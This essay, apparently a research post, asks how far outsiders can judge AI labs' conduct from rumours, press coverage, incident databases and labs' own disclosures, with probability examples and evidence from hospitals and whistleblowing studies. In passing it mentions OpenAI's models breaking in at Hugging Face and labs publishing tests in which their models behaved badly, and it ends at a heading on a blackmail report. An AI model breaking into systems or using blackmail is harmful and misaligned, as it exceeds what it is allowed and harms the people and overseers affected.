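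*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports Balesni's belief that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The company replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Outsiders can't tell which account is right from what the two sides have published. Someone leaking secrets might turn on disappearing messages, but so might anyone careful about privacy. The researchers want to clear their names, and OpenAI wants to show that it doesn't punish critics.

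Either way, OpenAI's remaining staff have learned that contact with an outside safety group can end in dismissal and a search of their phones. Korbak and colleagues wrote that people they used to work with had become afraid to speak. Nobody independent has measured that fear, but staff previously had at least some freedom to criticize the company. Korbak had posted in September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026). If staff now talk less, a year without reported misconduct at OpenAI after October 2026 will be weaker evidence of good conduct than such a year before it.

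The dismissals also illustrate how quickly news gets out of OpenAI. The three wrote that they had not told the press, yet the story appeared within days.

### Leaving Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind staff criticise their employer in public too. On 15 July 2026 Alex Turner, a research scientist who had resigned, published *Why I left Google DeepMind*. He had spent months trying to stop Google from selling its AI to the American military without binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. About 250 colleagues signed a petition he organised. He also sent his own 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight to Demis Hassabis, the lab's chief executive. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it, but Turner never received their assessment.

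Senior managers assured Turner that Google would not sign such a deal. Google signed one in late April and never announced it internally, so even Turner, who had campaigned on the subject for months, learned about it from a private group chat on Signal.

It is debatable whether Google DeepMind broke a commitment. In 2018, Hassabis and the lab signed a pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Google removed its ban on weapons work from its published principles in February 2025, and Hassabis has insisted that the principles haven't changed. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner rejects the defence that selling AI without forbidding its use in such weapons is different from supporting them. His reason is that Google gave up its power to restrict how the military uses the technology. He also credits Google with an ethics review that apparently led it to stop bidding for a drone contract.

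Even a very frank resignation essay includes only what its author feels free to tell. Turner did not print the whole petition, because he had told its signatories that it was not public, and he would not describe a lunch at which he sought help from Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist.

Others at the lab spoke while they still worked there. Fortune (2026) reported in May that several employees, including Turner, were openly criticising the deal. Sofia Liguori, an engineer in Britain, complained to Bloomberg that the company had answered workers' concerns by encouraging them to trust its leaders, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she later resigned over the lab's military contracts. Google DeepMind's staff are clearly willing to speak up, at least about military work. But they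 were mostly objecting to a deal that the press had already reported, which is easier than revealing something nobody outside knows. Their protests are therefore only weak evidence that they would expose a hidden deception.

### Who hears the gossip

Most of what insiders know never appears in an essay or a court claim, but friends and former colleagues hear some of it. The three people OpenAI dismissed had plenty of both. According to Korbak and colleagues, Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Balesni had helped found the safety group Apollo Research, and Wang had led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute. People who move between jobs like this take news with them. Many of them live in the Bay Area or post on the same forums, so a story about OpenAI or Anthropic can reach someone like Stein-Perlman in many ways.

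Information has fewer ways to get from Google DeepMind to that circle. Many of the lab's staff live in London, and they can argue among themselves inside a very large company. Turner's first protest drew more than 125 heart reactions in a discussion channel that only the lab's staff could read. The New York Times did find out about his petition, so internal protests can become public, but a newspaper is more likely to pick up a protest by hundreds of people than a small lie told to one team.

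News about Chinese companies can reach readers abroad if it first spreads widely in China. In 2021 an employee of Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, accused her manager and a client of sexual assault after her internal complaints had brought no action. Her post went viral on the company's intranet and on Chinese social media, and the foreign press reported it. Alibaba dismissed the manager, but according to the Future of Life Institute it later dismissed her too, along with ten colleagues who had publicised the case internally. Less prominent news, such as gossip about a broken safety promise at DeepSeek, might not reach English-speaking readers.

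In a 2013 paper on rumour, Axel Gelfert connected this to Goldberg's work on relying on news coverage. People have little need of rumours when official sources cover a subject well, but when coverage is poor, a rumour may carry information that is unavailable elsewhere. It can therefore make sense to trust rumours more as trust in official sources falls. For example, employees who hear nothing from management about a military contract have good reason to take rumours in a Signal group seriously.

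How much a researcher can learn from an absence of rumours about a lab depends on whom they know there and what those people would be willing to repeat. A researcher with a dozen friends at Anthropic and none at Mistral learns something from two years without bad gossip about Anthropic, but almost nothing from the same lack of gossip about Mistral. Even friends who happily gossip about a colleague's resignation may keep quiet about something that could cost them their equity.

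### The warnings about Sam Bankman-Fried

Even a close community can fail to pass on a warning. Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 with help from people in effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible and has many members in AI safety. In 2018 several senior colleagues fell out with him and left. Time magazine reported in March 2023 that some of them had warned leaders of the movement, from 2018 onwards, that he was dishonest and negligent. The movement went on to accept large donations from him. His exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

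By 2021, some leaders of the effective altruism movement had heard warnings that Bankman-Fried was untrustworthy, but they discussed them only in private. An ordinary member, hearing nothing, might have concluded that he was trustworthy, because news usually spread in such a small and talkative community. Anyone who published the warnings would have been accusing a rich and popular donor based on a business quarrel, and people who heard them could tell themselves that former partners often speak badly of each other.

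The warnings were also about how he ran Alameda, before FTX existed, so nobody in 2018 could have warned of the theft of FTX customers' money. The gossip was still a reason to look harder at him, and someone could have acted on it.

### False rumours

An obvious objection is that gossip is unreliable. Suppose a badly run lab has a 60% chance of setting off a true rumour in a given year, and a well-run lab has no chance of doing so. Without false rumours, r_G would be zero and any rumour would prove bad management. If each lab also has an independent 50% chance of attracting a false rumour, r_G rises to 0.5 and r_B to 0.8. Hearing a rumour would then raise a reader's probability that the lab is badly run from, say, 50% to only 62%.

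Hearing no rumour raises the probability that the lab is well run to 71% with or without the false rumours, because the false rumours halve the chance of silence at both well-run and badly run labs. So the objection is a good reason to doubt the rumours people hear, but the absence of rumours is still evidence that a lab is well run.

The result changes if false rumours mostly affect well-run labs, perhaps because their staff feel freer to talk. If the chance of a false rumour is 50% at a well-run lab but 20% at a badly run one, silence raises the probability that a lab is well run only to 61%.

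Formal accusations can raise r_G too. A senior Google sales employee in London claimed that the company had retaliated against her for reporting a manager, but a judge dismissed all three of her claims. The Future of Life Institute still lists the case, with its outcome, in Google's record. A case at OpenAI remains unresolved. In early 2026 the company dismissed a safety executive who had opposed its plans for AI erotica. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, and she called the allegation "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. If OpenAI was right, a well-run lab would have received the same bad press.

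Rumours can also damage the people who might report misconduct, and an employee who expects to be talked about has another reason to keep quiet. Korbak and colleagues complained of rumours about them at OpenAI, including one about a memo to the board that nobody had raised with them. They also denied leaking details of a new model to a news site.

Some rumours are specific enough to check. Habryka gave no source for his claim about Anthropic's agreements, but it described a particular kind of contract, so the company could confirm it within days. A rumour that a lab has a "bad culture" is too vague to confirm or deny, so it can persist for years even if the lab is well run.

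## Does press coverage follow misconduct or fame?

Few people know anyone who works at an AI lab, so the public relies mostly on the press. The number of bad stories about a lab would be a fair guide to its conduct if reporters covered the labs that behaved worst, but it mostly measures fame if they cover the labs that interest readers. Several organisations now collect and count published reports of harm from AI, and their methods show how a news story comes to be counted against a company.

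### From news story to database entry

The best-known collection of AI incidents is the AI Incident Database. According to the database, compilers found some early entries by searching Google and opening the promising links on the first three pages of results. That method favours stories that are already popular.

Today anyone can submit a published source, such as an article or a court filing, to the AI Incident Database. According to Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, editors then save the source as a report and check that it describes a specific event that caused harm or nearly did. They also ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without an AI system. They add the report to the event's existing entry or, if there isn't one, create an entry that names the system's developer, its user and whoever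 it harmed.

The AI Incident Database groups reports of the same event, so a hundred articles about one event count as one incident. This removes some of the effect of fame. For example, the break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face is a single entry with 12 reports attached. But merging reports cannot account for events that no journalist covered.

The editors' interests also affect the counts. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes the 148 incidents that the database added between May and July 2026. At least 15 of them, about a tenth, concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election had prompted Atherton to search the local press for earlier cases. The press had already covered these cases, but they entered the database because Atherton looked for them, so their share of the new entries is a poor estimate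 of Kosovo's share of the world's AI harm.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has automated nearly the whole process. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a system that starts with Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, which caused harm; hazards, which could plausibly cause harm; and unrelated news. The models also label each article, and if most articles about an event share a label that differs from the event's, the event takes that label. Another model writes a summary from three articles, chosen partly by how highly their outlets rank in their own countries, and checks whether the event is already listed.

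The monitor gathers articles for four days after an event. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to be listed as a separate event, so a story that stays in the news can be counted more than once. Duplicates also appear within a single day. On 4 December 2026, the monitor had two entries about Bitcoin falling below $50,000 on fears that AI would break its encryption.

Famous companies can appear in incident databases without doing anything wrong. In November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed a protest on the day of Anthropic's stock market flotation as a hazard, along with Google's choice of a rocket to launch experimental satellites.

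AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is an independent collection. People write its entries, but they too work largely from published reports. The collection covers controversies, so it can include disputes about how a company behaved.

The AI Incident Database leaves out most misconduct by people at labs, however much the press writes about it. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to exclude stories in which an AI company is involved but no AI system helped cause the harm. That rules out OpenAI's exit agreements and its reported failure to give the Superalignment team the computing power it had promised. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to classify the database's entries. It places only 2% of incidents before a system's release, when a lab makes many of its safety decisions.

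### Counts by developer

The MIT AI Risk Initiative also counts incidents by who developed the AI system. Among incidents since 2015 that involved one of the ten most frequently reported developers, OpenAI accounts for 14% and Meta for 10%. The number of incidents involving OpenAI rose sharply in 2023, after it released ChatGPT in November 2022. For almost half of all incidents, the developer is unknown.

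The ten developers probably include labels for unknown developers, so OpenAI's share among named companies is probably well above 14%. If all ten were named companies, the other eight would share the remaining 76%, an average of 9.5% each, which would put them almost level with Meta. Atherton and McGregor warn that labels for unknown developers distort the database's totals.

MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports that the tracker has since grown to 1,600 incidents, and MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) announced plans to reclassify the whole database, but neither gives new shares by developer. The update also compared language models with two expert reviewers on ten incidents. The reviewers agreed only modestly with each other about how severe the harms were, so weighting each company's count by severity would not yet make comparisons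 between companies reliable.

OpenAI could top the list because it behaves worse, because more people use its products, or because reporters cover it more closely. The expected number of reports about a lab is roughly its number of users, times the rate of harm per user, times the chance that a given harm becomes public. If one lab has ten times as many users as another, and each harm is twice as likely to reach the press, there will be twenty times as many reports about it even if their products are equally safe.

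The 2023 jump fits a growth in users and press attention better than a change in conduct. OpenAI's standards may have slipped that year, but its audience certainly changed, because a company known mainly to programmers and researchers now had one of the world's most popular consumer products. The whole database also grew, from fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 to 362 in 2025, according to Globaia's *The Risks*. In Booth's *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (2026), Atherton attributes part of the recent rise to closer media attention.

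The number of users alone probably doesn't explain OpenAI's lead. The first 122 titles in Atherton's list name ChatGPT ten times, xAI's Grok five times, Google's Gemini three times and Anthropic's Claude once. DeepSeek and Mistral don't appear. Gemini has 950 million monthly users, so ChatGPT would need over three billion to have the same rate of reported harm per user. These counts are small, though, and some of the incidents happened when Gemini had fewer users. People may also confide in ChatGPT more, and several of the cases began with personal conversations. But ChatGPT is also the best-known chatbot, so police officers and reporters may be quicker to ask about it.

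Grok's five mentions are harder to explain by popularity. Booth reports that after an update in late December 2025, people used Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children, with one estimate putting the rate at 6,700 sexualised images an hour. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot, and xAI restricted the feature after the uproar. Musk's fame may have drawn more coverage, but the press was reporting a serious failure by the lab.

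Meta's share partly reflects its social media business. Atherton told Booth that when scams circulate on Facebook or Instagram, Meta is implicated, but nobody reports which tools the scammers used. Those entries can therefore count against Meta even if its AI models had no part in the scam.

A better test would compare each lab's bad press with its press overall. The OECD has a chart that does this, but only for AI as a whole. It shows that coverage of incidents and hazards has grown lately but shrunk as a share of all AI news. The same calculation for each lab would show whether OpenAI gets more bad press than its fame would explain. Atherton and McGregor advise against using the counts to compare how safe companies are without some such adjustment.

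Some campaigners compile a file on a single company. In June 2025 two American watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published The OpenAI Files, a long online dossier on OpenAI's leadership, restructuring and safety record. They drew largely on existing reporting and public documents. A dossier like this saves readers months of searching and can reveal a pattern that is hard to see in separate stories. But the groups chose the company first and then looked for its faults. A reader can't fairly compare OpenAI's record with Mistral's unless someone has searched Mistral's past just as thoroughly.

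### Labs covered mainly in Chinese

Atherton and McGregor expect the database to overrepresent rich countries, prominent companies and stories in English. They ask editors to search in other languages when they can. The 2026 batch does include a humanoid robot that reportedly kicked a boy at a demonstration in Xinjiang and a robotaxi that hit two pedestrians in Zhuzhou. Bystanders could see both events, but they would not see a broken promise inside DeepSeek's offices.

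The OECD's monitor picks up much smaller Chinese stories. In November 2026 it listed an AI fire-fighting system at a ski resort in Hebei that had sprayed water at a barbecue stall. So language is unlikely to be the only reason foreigners hear so little about conduct inside Chinese labs. Chinese journalists also work under censorship, which can keep a story from being published at all.

Outsiders can find some faults without Chinese sources. In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a security company, found that anyone on the internet could open a DeepSeek database containing users' chat histories. They examined DeepSeek's security because its latest model had just made the company famous around the world.

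Harm that starts in China can also add to an American company's record. One entry in Atherton's list concerns accounts linked to China that reportedly used ChatGPT in covert campaigns about American AI policy. If a similar campaign had used a Chinese model, OpenAI and other companies with staff who look for such activity might have found nothing.

### When monitors look harder

Human rights researchers have long argued about whether a country's worsening record means that its conduct is getting worse. Much of their data comes from annual country reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department, which are then coded into scores. These reports have grown more detailed since the 1970s and cover more kinds of abuse. Clark and Sikkink (2010), in *Information Effects and Human Rights Data*, argued that a country can therefore appear to get worse when monitors have only learned more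 about it. They called this the "human rights information paradox".

Clark and Sikkink looked for the effect in Latin America and found that scores were related to report length even after they allowed for the level of abuse. In Brazil, the scores for later years of widespread police abuse were close to those for the earlier period of large-scale killings and disappearances. They also compared scores with the deaths and disappearances that truth commissions had documented in five countries. Countries that reached the worst scores tended to keep them, so the data showed deterioration more readily than improvement. Clark and Sikkink judged the effects of better information to be mild to moderate.

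*Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time* (Fariss, 2014) argues that monitors had come to look harder for abuse, look in more places and classify more acts as abuse, and it tries to measure how far their standards had changed. In Guatemala, for example, state agents frequently made opponents disappear during the 1960s and 1970s, but Amnesty didn't document this until 1976 because disappearances were not among its initial concerns.

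To detect changes in the monitors' standard, Fariss used records of extreme events such as genocides and mass killings as a steadier comparison. Researchers update these records as new evidence emerges. Fariss built two statistical models, one that held the monitors' standard constant and one that let it change from year to year. Human rights seemed to have barely improved in 35 years under the constant standard, but the same data showed an improvement when the standard could change.

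That result depends on whether the records of extreme events are a fair comparison. If governments stopped committing massacres but tortured as many prisoners as before, their change in methods could appear in the model as a change in the monitors' standards. Two other political scientists, Cingranelli and Filippov, dispute that the standard changed at all, and Fariss has replied that they offer little evidence.

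OpenAI's record of reported misconduct has probably grown for similar reasons. Far more reporters cover the company than in 2021, and they have many more former employees to call. Readers also now treat non-disparagement agreements at a lab as a scandal, although such agreements are common in other industries. OpenAI's conduct may also have changed. If more reporting and stricter standards had as modest an effect on labs' records as Clark and Sikkink found for countries, they couldn't explain a record many times longer than a rival's.

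### When reporters leave

Press attention can also deter misconduct, because managers who expect reporters to find out have a reason to avoid it. If so, a famous lab should behave better than an obscure one.

*When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) studied what American companies did after a local daily newspaper closed. It measured misconduct by federal agencies' penalties rather than news stories, so the loss of a newspaper didn't automatically reduce the count. The offences ranged from unsafe workplaces to defrauding the government. The 33 closures in the study affected 1,357 factories, shops and other sites. The researchers compared the change at each site, from the three years before a closure to the three years after, with the change at sites where no newspaper had closed.

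After a closure, violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%, relative to the comparison sites. Releases of toxic chemicals rose by about 18%. Penalties rose much more than the number of violations, which suggests that the offences became more serious.

Heese and colleagues found good evidence against the idea that declining towns were losing their newspapers and their standards at the same time. Before the closures, the affected sites had followed the same trend as the others. The result also held when the researchers used the arrival of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising from newspapers, to predict which papers would close. More inspections don't seem to explain the rise either, because workplace safety inspectors did not significantly change how often they visited.

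Bad news about these companies stopped appearing in the local paper just as their conduct got worse, so anyone who relied on the paper to judge them would have misjudged them.

The effect was concentrated among large companies and those with the most local coverage, which had the most scrutiny to lose, although the statistical evidence for this was weak. Heese, quoted in Talking Biz News, explains that a company can pay the regulator's penalty without damage to its reputation if the local media don't make a fuss. *The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Firm Behavior* reports a similar change after the Wall Street Journal closed its Boston bureau in 2009, when local firms became more likely to misstate their accounts.

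Press coverage doesn't always restrain companies. Heese and colleagues cite one study in which firms didn't change executives' pay in response to coverage, and another in which newspapers wrote too favourably about local firms that bought advertising. AI labs also have financial ties to the press. News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, agreed in 2024 to license its articles to OpenAI. The Journal still reported the October dismissals at OpenAI, so the deal hasn't stopped it from publishing damaging stories.

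If fame makes misconduct both rarer and easier to discover, silence about a famous lab should be more reassuring than silence about an obscure one. In this example, a reader starts with a 50% probability that each lab is well run. The famous lab gets more reports of real misconduct, and also more false or trivial reports when it is well run.

| | Famous lab | Obscure lab |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an adverse report if well run | 40% | 10% |
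| Chance of an adverse report if badly run | 90% | 30% |
| Probability that it is well run, after silence | 86% | 56% |
| Probability that it is well run, after a report | 31% | 25% |

The table leaves out deterrence. If press attention raises the famous lab's starting probability of good conduct to 60%, that probability becomes 90% when no misconduct is reported and is still 40% after a report. A reader who discounts some of OpenAI's bad press because so many reporters cover the company should, for the same reason, be more impressed by an equally famous lab with no bad press.

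No lab that the press covers as closely as OpenAI stays out of trouble for long, so the argument is most useful for particular kinds of misconduct that outsiders look for, such as false accounts. Fear of the press gives managers a reason to hide misconduct as well as to avoid it, and a lab can hide a broken internal promise more easily than a factory can hide a chemical leak from its neighbours.

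## Can a lab with more reported faults be the better behaved one?

Some adverse reports about a lab come from the lab itself. A careful lab looks for faults in its models and publishes what it finds, while a careless lab may not look and a dishonest one may hide the results. If this difference is large enough, a well-run lab is more likely than a badly run one to have an adverse report, which is the reverse of what most of the examples so far have assumed. In that case r_G is greater than r_B, and the absence of reports is evidence against good conduct.

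Suppose a well-run lab has a 60% chance of drawing at least one adverse report in a given year, and a badly run lab has a 30% chance. The likelihood ratio of good to bad conduct for a year with no reports is then 0.4 / 0.7, or 0.57. A reader who thought good and bad conduct equally likely should lower the probability of good conduct to 36% after a year with no reports, and raise it to 67% after a year with at least one.

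A well-run lab can have fewer faults than a badly run one and still have more of them reported. Suppose the well-run lab has 10 faults and 40% become public, while the badly run lab has 30 and 10% become public. Readers then hear of four faults at the well-run lab and three at the other.

It also matters who made the report. Suppose outsiders have a 20% chance of exposing a fault at either lab. Independently, the well-run lab has a 50% chance of publishing a fault itself, and the badly run lab has a 12.5% chance. The total chance that a fault is reported is still 60% at the well-run lab and 30% at the badly run one, but these figures separate a lab's own disclosures from outsiders' reports.

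| What the reader sees | Chance if well run | Chance if badly run | Probability that the lab is well run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 70% | 36% |
| A report from outsiders only | 10% | 17.5% | 36% |
| A disclosure by the lab | 50% | 12.5% | 80% |

Here a report from outsiders is no worse for the lab than silence, because outsiders are equally likely to find a fault at either lab. The reader's opinion of the lab falls only because the lab itself published nothing. If outsiders had a 40% chance of finding a fault at the badly run lab, silence would leave the probability of good conduct at 43%, and a report from outsiders with none from the lab would lower it to 22%.

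A long list of faults can be a good sign if the lab published them itself, but this is more plausible for faults in models than for misconduct. A lab may well publish a test in which its model behaved badly, but managers rarely announce that they have misled someone. Anthropic, for example, acknowledged its secret non-disparagement agreements only after Habryka had written about them. A long list of broken promises that other people exposed is therefore still a bad sign.

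### Why a silent firm looks bad

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that buyers should assume the worst about a seller who keeps quiet about quality. To apply this to AI labs, suppose five of them had the same outside audit and scored 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20. Each lab can publish its score or keep it secret, but cannot publish a false one. The public knows the five scores but not which lab got which, so it judges each silent lab by the average score of all the silent labs.

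1. If all five labs keep quiet, the public rates each of them at 60. The labs with 100 and 80 do better by publishing, so they publish.
2. The three silent labs now average 40, so the lab with 60 publishes.
3. The last two average 30, so the lab with 40 publishes.
4. Only the lab with 20 is still silent, and the public can work out its score.

Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked perfectly, nobody would need to force labs to disclose, because silence would look as bad as a confession. But it requires that publishing costs nothing, that nobody can lie, and that the public knows each lab has a score and follows the reasoning to the end.

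Ronald Dye, an accounting researcher, showed in 1985 that unravelling stops when investors cannot tell whether a firm has anything to disclose. Suppose there are now ten labs, and only five have had the audit, with the same scores as before. The other five have nothing to publish, and the public expects them to average 60. If the audited labs with 40 and 20 stay silent, the seven silent labs have an expected average of about 51, so silence lowers the public's estimate of a lab by only about nine points. The lab with 60 still gains by publishing, but the labs with 40 and 20 now gain by staying silent, because the public cannot tell them from labs that never had an audit.

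The more certain the public is that a lab has looked for faults, the more it can infer from the lab's silence. If the public knew that nine labs in ten had had the audit, only labs with the lowest score would gain by hiding it, and a silent lab would get a rating of about 34. Requiring every lab to run the same tests would therefore make silence more informative, even if labs didn't have to publish the results. Without such a rule, a lab that expects a bad score can skip the audit and still get a rating of 51. Similarly, OpenAI's silence about the RubyGems attack was hard to interpret because outsiders didn't know whether anyone at the company was aware of it.

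People may also be too trusting. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a game in which a sender had private information and a receiver had to act without it unless the sender disclosed it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and on average those expectations were right. Many receivers were not suspicious enough when a sender disclosed nothing, at least without repeated feedback.

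Hiding a low score can be worthwhile when some readers are trusting. In the example with five audited labs, suppose half the public assumes that any silent lab is average and rates it at 60. The other half correctly infers that only the labs that scored 40 and 20 are silent, and rates each at 30. A silent lab's average rating is then 45, so the lab that scored 40 does better by staying silent, and unravelling stops there.

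Readers who trust a silent AI lab usually don't learn what it withheld, so they seldom get the feedback that might make them more suspicious.

### Hospitals that find more errors

Hospitals provide the best-known evidence that a worse record can go with better practice. Amy Edmondson, who studies how organisations learn, found that units with better leaders had more recorded drug errors, when she had expected fewer, according to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her 1996 paper.

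Edmondson's paper begins with a nurse who noticed that a heart patient was receiving the wrong drug. The patient had arrived more than 24 hours earlier, and at least six health workers had since been responsible for the patient's care. An error like this is recorded only if someone notices it and is willing to report it.

Edmondson studied eight units in two city teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential written reports. They detected between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days, depending on the unit. Units whose staff rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly in a survey had more detected errors, with a correlation of 0.74, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly.

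The link remained after accounting for how ill the patients were, which makes it less likely that the better-led units made more mistakes because they had sicker patients. Unpreventable harm from drugs, which should also be more common among sicker patients, was unrelated to how staff rated their unit.

The better-led units seem to have reported a larger share of their errors. Errors that investigators knew about only from voluntary reports had a correlation of 0.79 with good coaching. For errors they also found in patients' charts, the correlation was 0.31, which could easily be chance with only eight units. If the better-led units had simply made more errors, the charts should have shown a similar pattern.

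A second researcher, who had not seen the error counts or the survey, observed each unit and ranked all eight by how openly staff discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error counts, apart from one unit. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse said the manager had made her feel "on trial" after she hurt a patient.

Edmondson could not count errors that nobody had detected, so her study doesn't show that the open units were safer. When willingness to report was measured directly, its link with the error counts was weaker and could also be due to chance. Her results still suggest that a tenfold difference in detected errors can come largely from how willing people are to speak up.

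A hospital's record also depends on how hard it looks for complications. In *Evaluation of surveillance bias*, Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013) studied vein clots in surgical patients, which were used as a measure of quality at American hospitals. The data covered 954,926 discharges from 2,786 hospitals, according to HealthDay. MDedge reported that hospitals with higher overall quality scores took the recommended steps to prevent clots slightly more often, 95.5% of the time in the top quarter against 93.3% in the bottom. Yet they had higher clot rates, even after the researchers adjusted for patients' risks.

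Doctors find these clots by scanning patients. For every thousand discharges, the quarter of hospitals that scanned least did 32 scans and found 5 clots, according to MDedge, while the quarter that scanned most did 167 and found 13.5. A patient comparing clot rates would have thought the hospitals that searched hardest were nearly three times as dangerous.

Some hospitals may have scanned more because more of their patients had symptoms. But the hospitals that scanned least found about one clot for every six scans, and those that scanned most found one for every twelve. So the hospitals that scanned most were probably also scanning patients whom others would have left alone, and finding clots that others would have missed. Similarly, a lab that tests its models five times as often as a rival, or goes back through its old tests as Anthropic did in 2026, will find more faults even if its models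 are no worse.

But more reporting doesn't always go with better results. PSNet's *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* describes an analysis of every report in Britain's national system for recording patient safety incidents. Hospitals that reported more incidents faced fewer legal claims and had a better safety culture, judging by staff surveys, though the links with staff attitudes were weak, with correlations of about 0.2. The number of reports wasn't linked to death rates or patients' satisfaction. The researchers advised against using reporting rates to measure a hospital's quality.

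Death rates are a crude measure of hospital safety because most people who die in hospital die of their illness. A hospital could handle errors much better without its death rate changing noticeably. The result is still a reason for caution about labs, because staff at a lab that reports many faults may feel free to speak, yet its models may do as much harm as other labs' models.

### Complaints inside companies

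Publicly traded American companies must give staff a way to report problems internally. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million such reports from more than 1,000 companies. Over half concerned personnel matters such as harassment or discrimination, and about 16% concerned bribery, false records and other business integrity issues. Fewer than 1% were about accounting, although Congress had required the systems because of worries about accounting.

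The companies with the most complaints later faced fewer fines and lawsuits than other companies, and the amounts were smaller. If complaints mainly reflected misconduct, these companies should have faced the most.

Stubben and Welch described an earlier version of the study in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). They compared companies whose use of the system differed by one standard deviation, a typical gap between a company and the average. Over the next three years, the company that used its system more had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements. Companies whose accounts showed more signs of manipulated earnings tended to use their systems less. The researchers found no evidence that active internal systems led more staff to complain to regulators.

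A company can easily get its number of complaints down to zero if its employees don't know about the reporting system or don't feel comfortable using it. Compliance officers told the researchers that many leadership teams had set zero complaints as a goal, according to NAVEX Global (2018), which sells reporting systems and supplied the study's data.

The study can't establish that complaints prevent lawsuits, because well-managed companies may encourage complaints and also avoid lawsuits for other reasons. That would matter a great deal to a manager deciding whether to buy a reporting system, but much less to an outsider judging a company, who needs only a sign of good management. Complaints can be a reliable sign of that even if they don't prevent lawsuits.

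People judging an AI lab from outside can see lawsuits and fines, but usually not internal complaints. In this study, companies with more internal complaints had less trouble with lawsuits and fines. If AI labs are similar, a lab that listens to its staff will tend to have a shorter public record, so r_G will be less than r_B after all. The study supports a favourable view of labs with many complaints only if outsiders can see the internal numbers.

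### Promises as exposure

A lab's exposure is the number of chances it had to fail, such as tests run, products released or promises made. Stein-Perlman noticed that labs that made more commitments had more to break, and this effect can be large enough that the lab with more reported faults is the better behaved one.

Suppose a well-run lab makes 40 promises and has an independent 5% chance of breaking each one. A badly run lab makes four promises and has an independent 25% chance of breaking each. The well-run lab breaks two promises on average, and the badly run lab breaks one. If every breach becomes public, the well-run lab has a 13% chance of a clean record and the badly run lab has a 32% chance. Dividing the breaches by the number of promises would show which lab was more reliable, but lists of misconduct rarely include the promises a lab kept.

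The best-known promises by AI companies are the eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from 15 companies in 2023 and from Apple in 2024. They included testing models for dangers, protecting them from theft and reporting on what they can do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched each company's own publications, up to the end of 2024, for evidence that it had kept them. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Meta scored 67%. The average was 53%, and Apple came last with 13%.

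OpenAI therefore came first in a study of kept promises, although it has had repeated disputes over broken ones. A company that promises a lot and publishes a lot can have both records. One of the five points OpenAI missed was for empowering its trust and safety teams, which required evidence that it gave them enough resources or authority. The Superalignment team had a similar complaint about its computing power.

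xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek did not sign the White House commitments, so they could not break them. xAI and Mistral did sign a different set at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, so they had some exposure.

In this study, Wang and colleagues gave a point only when they found evidence in a company's own publications, so a company that kept a commitment without publishing evidence got no point for it. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a company broke its promises. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything. The researchers accept that secrecy can be reasonable, because describing how a company protects its models might help someone steal them. Eleven of the 16 companies got no points for protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

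A lab that cares mainly about its record would do best to make vague promises, or none, because it is hard to show that a vague promise has been broken. Companies committed to "protecting children", for example, but nobody can say exactly when a company has failed to do so. Meta got the point for this commitment because it works with child protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The two people who scored each question disagreed about a quarter of the time at first, partly because the commitments were so vague.

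A lab that makes more promises has more chances to be caught breaking one, but that doesn't excuse breaking them. A researcher might have joined OpenAI because of the computing power it had promised. And a company that makes 40 promises without meaning to keep them isn't well run.

### The blackmail report

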